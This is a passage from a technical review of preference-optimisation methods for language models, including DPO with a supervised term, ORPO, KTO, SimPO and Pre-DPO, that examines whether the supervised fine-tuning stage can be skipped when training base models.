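DPO improved some scores, so the paper's description of it as collapsing "across the board" is too strong. The 7B model did better on code blocks after DPO than before any training. The 3B model scored 47.2 on random spans after DPO, compared with 41.7 for both the untrained model and SFT, but its Delulu score fell from 45.9 to 13.3.

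The study used only SFT on actual base models, training CodeLlama-7B and StarCoder2-7B on the same 100,000 correct completions. On Delulu, CodeLlama's score rose from 23.6 to 58.7. Cutting the base model's output to the right number of lines raised its score to 46.2 without any training, so almost two-thirds of the apparent gain could have come from learning when to stop. For StarCoder2, which rose from 43.9 to 59.3, the share was about 28%. On code blocks, both base models scored higher with their output cut this way than the SFT models did.

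A base model can therefore need to learn when to stop even without a chat format. For CodeLlama, this mattered more than learning better content. The toxicity tests didn't reveal this need because they ended every continuation after about 20 tokens. In a code editor, cutting the output isn't a practical substitute for training because it requires knowing how many lines the right answer has.

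## Which changes to the loss or the reference replace the supervised stage?

The most direct replacement for the supervised stage is to add a likelihood term on the chosen responses to the preference loss, because that term is the SFT loss. In some experiments, base models trained with KTO, which scores responses one at a time, have also matched SFT-trained models. Changing the reference model is a much weaker substitute because it changes how much each pair counts but can't teach the model anything that isn't in the pair.

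### A likelihood term on the chosen responses

The simplest version adds the SFT loss to the DPO loss, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

CPO (contrastive preference optimization) has the same added term but no reference model. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and rejected responses, its loss is

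$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)-\ell_w$$

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) also works without a reference model, and compares odds instead of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the preference term. Liu and colleagues also describe ULMA, which applies the SFT loss to good responses and a DPO-style loss to bad ones.

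The gradient shows why the extra term matters to a base model. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again be the gradients of the two responses' log probabilities, and let $k=\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ be DPO's weight on a pair with margin $m$. With the SFT term added to DPO, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$(k+\alpha)\,g_w-k\,g_l$$

If both responses open with the same words, the contributions of those words to the DPO gradient cancel, leaving only $\alpha$ times the SFT gradient. The same applies to the end-of-turn token and anything else the two responses share. The SFT term therefore trains a base model to answer and stop even when every pair compares two complete answers.

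The extra term also makes likelihood displacement much less likely. Under plain DPO, a small step lowers the chosen response's probability if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. With the extra term, $g_w\cdot g_l$ has to be larger than $(1+\alpha/k)\|g_w\|^2$. At the start of training with beta at 0.1, $k$ is 0.05, so an $\alpha$ of 1 raises the threshold to $21\|g_w\|^2$.

These numbers also show that such a loss may contain little preference learning. If the program sums the SFT loss over all tokens, the chosen response's gradient has a weight of 1.05 and the rejected one's has a weight of 0.05, so the first steps are almost pure SFT. If it averages the loss over a 200-token response instead, the weights become 0.055 and 0.05, and the run is much closer to plain DPO. Two papers can therefore report the same $\alpha$ for very different training.

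Applying one of these losses to a base model removes the separate SFT stage, but the model still learns to copy every chosen response token by token. This probably explains why CPO without an SFT stage roughly matched SFT alone on MT-Bench in Saeidi and colleagues' Mistral experiments, while DPO without one fell short. The SFT term in these losses should matter less if the base model already answers questions, and it didn't help iterative DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

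### One stage or two

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) tested whether a combined loss does as well as two separate stages, using ORPO and a related method, ASFT, on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The one-stage runs applied the full loss to the base model for one or two epochs. The two-stage runs used SFT for one epoch and then the preference loss, with or without the SFT term, for another.

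All the training data came from UltraFeedback. This makes the comparison fairer than the one in the earlier Mistral experiments, where the SFT models had extra training data. The researchers also tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

A separate SFT stage improved both methods. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the best results require moving the SFT term into its own stage and adding a beta parameter to the remaining preference loss. After tuning, none of the methods they compared outperformed DPO. A one-stage loss can therefore train a base model, but it seems to give up some quality for a simpler procedure.

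The learning rates may be part of the reason. For the one-stage runs, the researchers searched between 6×10⁻⁶ and 1×10⁻⁵. For the two-stage runs, they used 6×10⁻⁶ for SFT and at most 1×10⁻⁶ for preference training. A combined loss must use one rate for both kinds of learning, so that rate may be too high for learning preferences or too low for learning the basic ability to answer.

Gorbatovski and colleagues had a different reason for expecting the separate stage to help. They show that the preference terms of ASFT and ORPO already contain the negative log likelihood of the chosen response, which would make the explicit SFT term redundant. ASFT's preference term is

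$$-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$$

and ORPO's is the same expression plus

$$\log\big(p_w(1-p_l)+p_l(1-p_w)\big)$$

The algebra is right, but the additional expression in ORPO's preference term can cancel the likelihood in that term. If a base model gives both responses a typical probability of 5% per token and training raises both to 30%, ASFT's preference term falls from 3.05 to 1.56, so training encourages the change. ORPO's stays at 0.693, its value whenever the two probabilities are equal. On a base model, ORPO therefore needs its explicit SFT term to make answers in general more likely. After an SFT stage, it can do without that term because the model has already learned to answer.

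The separate supervised stage can be small. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat before preference training. With 5% to 10% of the dialogues (about 10,000 to 21,000), most methods reached at least 95% of their score with the full set. Small amounts of SFT also helped in mathematics, though the amounts here are larger. The researchers also ran the methods on the base model without SFT, but they used settings tuned on SFT models, which puts DPO-only training at a disadvantage.

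*Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) argues against running SFT and DPO as separate stages, because each stage optimises one objective and ignores the other. The model moves back and forth between the two objectives and ends far from a good compromise. But the paper analyses DPO followed by SFT, as when a developer continues to train an aligned model, and in that order SFT can undo what the model learned from preferences. The argument is weaker for a base model trained in the usual order, where SFT comes first and supplies an ability that DPO relies on.

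*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* reports that ORPO depends less than DPO on starting from an SFT model. The paper describes runs with and without SFT, but its benchmark tables show preference training from SFT models, so the tables can't confirm this. DPO usually did better than ORPO in those tables. On Llama-3.1-8B with UltraFeedback, for example, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.4% for SFT, 12.9% for ORPO and 18.9% for DPO.

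The paper prints a few replies from Llama-8B models that it labels as having had no SFT before preference training. When asked what glucose does in the body, the DPO and ORPO models both gave sensible explanations. Given the opening "After watching the film, I felt", both replied like a chat assistant congratulating a user, although a base model would normally continue the sentence. This suggests that preference training alone can make a base model reply like an assistant. However, two prompts are weak evidence, and the researchers fixed the number of tokens in every reply, so the samples don't show whether either model can end a reply on its own.

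### How KTO scores single responses

The loss for KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) compares a single response's log ratio, $r=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with a reference point $z_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

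The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of response, with $\lambda_y$ standing for whichever applies. Both are usually 1. In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the model in training from the reference model, but computing it would require sampling from the model throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's response. They average the log ratios of these mismatched responses and replace a negative average with zero.

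After SFT on the same desirable responses, this estimate quickly approaches zero, so a developer can leave it out. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it necessary when there is no SFT.

If a developer splits every preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable response and weights them equally, KTO's initial gradient on the full dataset points in the same direction as DPO's. Features common to both kinds of response cancel on average, as they do within a DPO pair. Any advantage over DPO must therefore come from later in training, or from unbalanced data or weights.

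Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO can do without SFT because it doesn't lengthen replies as DPO does. The reference point, $z_0$, might help prevent this lengthening. If training raises the probability of all answer-like text, $z_0$ rises as well, so a desirable response gains little from the general increase.

This can't be the whole explanation, because $z_0$ doesn't adjust for the length of each response. In the earlier example of a uniform rise per token, a 400-token response gained a reward of 2 and a 100-token response gained 0.5. If a batch contains equal numbers of both, the reference point is 1.25. A long desirable response is 0.75 above it and a short undesirable one is 0.75 below it, so the KTO loss still falls. The estimate of $z_0$ also uses responses from the dataset, so it doesn't measure what the model writes after its own answer.

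KTO's treatment of extreme cases may matter more. DPO gives the greatest weight to pairs that the model ranks badly. At a margin $m$ of −6, its weighting factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.998. KTO's corresponding factor is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, where $u=\beta(r-z_0)$, which is only 0.0025 when $u$ is 6 or −6. Log ratios add up over tokens, so long responses tend to reach extreme values first, and KTO then gives them little weight. This could limit lengthening, though this is an inference.

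Experiments on Zephyr's SFT model give it some indirect support. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained that model on UltraFeedback for one epoch with several losses.

| Training after SFT | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with $\log\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
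| KTO without a reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |

Removing the reference point lowered the score on each test by about four points. Replacing $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$, which keeps the gradient large on badly scored responses as in DPO, lowered it by about ten. The shape of the loss function therefore mattered more than the reference point on these tests. But the model had already been through SFT, and the scores don't measure length.

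KTO may also cope better than DPO when people disagree. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer response A to response B and the rest prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum can still give B the higher probability if the reference model favoured B strongly enough. With beta at 0.1, this happens if the reference made B more than about 58 times as likely as A, a gap of about 4 in log probability. In the earlier invented example, the gap in favour of the rejected response was larger than this under both references, at 50 for the base model and 10 for the SFT model. In such a case, KTO's update makes A more likely relative to B, although it may not make A the more likely of the two.

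### What KTO achieved without SFT

The clearest result on a more recent base model comes from the earlier Llama-3 8B comparison. KTO scored 11.25 on length-controlled AlpacaEval without SFT and 10.59 with it. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning raised the SFT version's score to 11.14, nearly as large a change as skipping SFT made. The chat scores with and without SFT are therefore too close to favour either approach.

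For a rough comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 after SFT on UltraFeedback alone. KTO applied to Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B scored 18.86 on AlpacaEval 2. On GSM8K, it scored 76.42, compared with 57.92 for KTO on the base model. So KTO can apparently replace an SFT stage on public data, but it did not make up for all the training Meta had given its instruction-tuned model.

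Model size may also affect whether the supervised stage can be skipped. In the older Llama experiments, KTO without SFT was competitive with SFT followed by KTO at 13 and 30 billion parameters. KTO was the only method Ethayarajh and colleagues tested for which this was true.

KTO can train on unpaired responses, which DPO can't. A developer could sample lists of questions and invented conversations from a base model and label them undesirable, without finding a better response to each prompt. Desirable and undesirable responses don't have to be equally common either. On Llama-7B, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses and increased the weight of the rest.

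A developer can also use the weights to prevent cancellation. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a total weight for desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times that for undesirable ones. At 1.5, a third of the initial push towards features common to both kinds of response remains uncancelled, so the setting acts somewhat like a small SFT term. Raising $\lambda_D$ to 1.33 lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score of Zephyr's SFT model from 52.6 to 45.4, but a base model has more to learn from those common features and might respond differently.

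### A stronger reference, or none

For a given model in training, the reference affects a DPO update only through the pair's weight, which limits what a better reference can do for a base model. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) therefore call the reference a "data weight adjuster" in *Pre-DPO*.

The earlier invented example illustrates the limit. The base model gives the chosen response a log probability of −300 and the rejected one −250, while the SFT reference gives them −120 and −110. Beta is 0.1. The table shows how DPO would treat the pair if training started from the base model but used a different reference.

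| Reference | Starting margin | Starting value of $\sigma(-m)$ | Lead of the rejected response when the margin reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| SFT model | −4 | 0.98 | 10 |
| None | −5 | 0.99 | 0 |

With the SFT reference, the pair has more weight and keeps it until the model comes much closer to ranking the responses correctly. This addresses a weakness of a base reference, which lets the pair's weight fade while the rejected response is still far ahead. But the model can reach a margin of 0 by lowering the rejected response to −290 and leaving the chosen response at −300. The chosen response would still be extremely unlikely, and the words that both responses share would still cancel. The developer would also have to train or obtain the SFT reference first.

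Pan and colleagues cite *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) as evidence that a stronger and more suitable reference can sometimes improve DPO. That study concentrated on stronger external models. Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting a reference to the chosen responses, which is a different remedy because their dialogue experiment also used the fitted model as the starting point and so included an SFT stage.

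Pre-DPO needs no outside model. A developer first trains an SFT model with DPO or with SimPO, which uses no reference. The resulting model becomes the reference for a second run, which starts from the original SFT model and uses the same pairs. If beta is the same in both runs, a pair that ended the first run with a margin of 2 starts the second with a weight $\sigma(-m)$ of 0.88, while a pair that ended with a margin of −2 starts at 0.12. The second run therefore concentrates on preferences the model was able to learn in the first.

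The method improved length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.5 points on average and scores on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, by 2.6. However, the paper's "Base" models had already gone through three epochs of SFT on UltraChat before preference training, so the results show that a better choice of weights can help a model that already answers prompts. If the first run started from an untouched base model and learned to ramble, the resulting model would probably guide the second run poorly.

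SimPO removes the reference altogether and compares average log probabilities per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

The lengths of the two responses are $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$, and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Without the reference, the loss for a base model is no longer tied to the statistics of web text and depends directly on which response is more likely under the model. But it still has no term that makes both responses more likely. If both responses begin with the same words and the chosen one is longer, dividing by length gives those words more weight in the rejected response, so SimPO lowers their probability. The chosen response is usually longer in public preference data.

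According to Pan and colleagues, SimPO can outperform DPO but is less robust and more likely to make a model forget what it knew. In an extreme case from *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Llama-3.2-3B trained with SimPO on two of the four datasets won no comparisons on Arena-Hard questions, while DPO won about 60%. The paper attributes this to SimPO's sensitivity to its settings. In the Zephyr experiments, removing the reference model from KTO also hurt performance, but much less.

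That paper's own method, COALA, also has no reference model. It freezes the language model and trains a small network on the model's hidden states to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. During generation, this network adjusts the probabilities of up to 50 likely next tokens, once every five tokens. The method needs little compute, but it can only select from continuations that are already likely under the frozen model. The paper acknowledges that it poorly suits tasks that require a fundamental change in how the model writes. Getting a base model to write answers that end properly, instead of web text, may well be such a task.

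ICDPO, another method in Liu and colleagues' survey, requires no fine-tuning. It puts example answers in the prompt and compares the model's probabilities with and without them. The examples partly replace SFT, as a suitable prompt did for some of the base models tested on mathematics.

### DPO with a supervised term before reinforcement learning

Recent training pipelines often use SFT to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *METIS-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced this step with DPO plus an SFT term. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The paper calls it a base model in the text but labels it "Instruct" in the results tables. Before training, it followed the required answer format on 42% of the training questions, so the experiment doesn't test an untouched base model.

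The researchers first trained this model briefly with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and used the trained model to generate 9,000 chosen responses. Both responses in each pair gave the correct answer, but only the chosen one followed the required format. If a rejected response also followed it, the researchers damaged its format, for example by removing the markers around the answer. They then trained the original model on these pairs with an SFT weight of 1 and followed this with a full GRPO stage.

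| Preparation before GRPO | Average of five benchmarks | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no GRPO | 43.31 | 38.20 |
| SFT | 47.65 | 43.60 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 50.02 | 48.73 |

MathVerse, a test of mathematics in diagrams, accounts for over two-fifths of the 2.4-point advantage over SFT. In an earlier comparison without GRPO, SFT learned the training format fastest, while DPO learned it more slowly but did better when the test required a different format. DPO with the SFT term best balanced these two strengths. This fits the gradient analysis, since the SFT term directly raises the probability of the required format while the preference comparison still penalises the alternatives.

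In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) also used DPO with an SFT term instead of a separate SFT stage. They adapted two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, for legal, tax and news work. Both models were already instruction-tuned, so this too is evidence about improving an assistant rather than creating one from a base model.

The first round of DPO used a mixture of datasets chosen by an automated search. It raised the model's scores by 9.1% on multilingual tasks and 5.1% on reasoning, and lowered them by 2.9% on coding and 3.3% on writing, all relative to the scores before DPO. These comparisons don't show whether an SFT stage would have done better or worse.

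The second round prepared the model for research tasks that require search tools. Many open models sometimes answered from memory and invented the web addresses they cited. To correct this, the researchers built pairs in which the rejected response answered immediately and the chosen one began with a search. The two responses differed in the behaviour the researchers wanted to teach, so that behaviour could not cancel out.

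Both projects designed some of their pairs to teach the missing behaviour instead of relying on the SFT term alone. A developer could do the same for a base model by pairing an answer that stops with the same answer followed by an invented user question. Plain DPO would then train the model to end its turn, although an SFT term would still help make the answer more likely.
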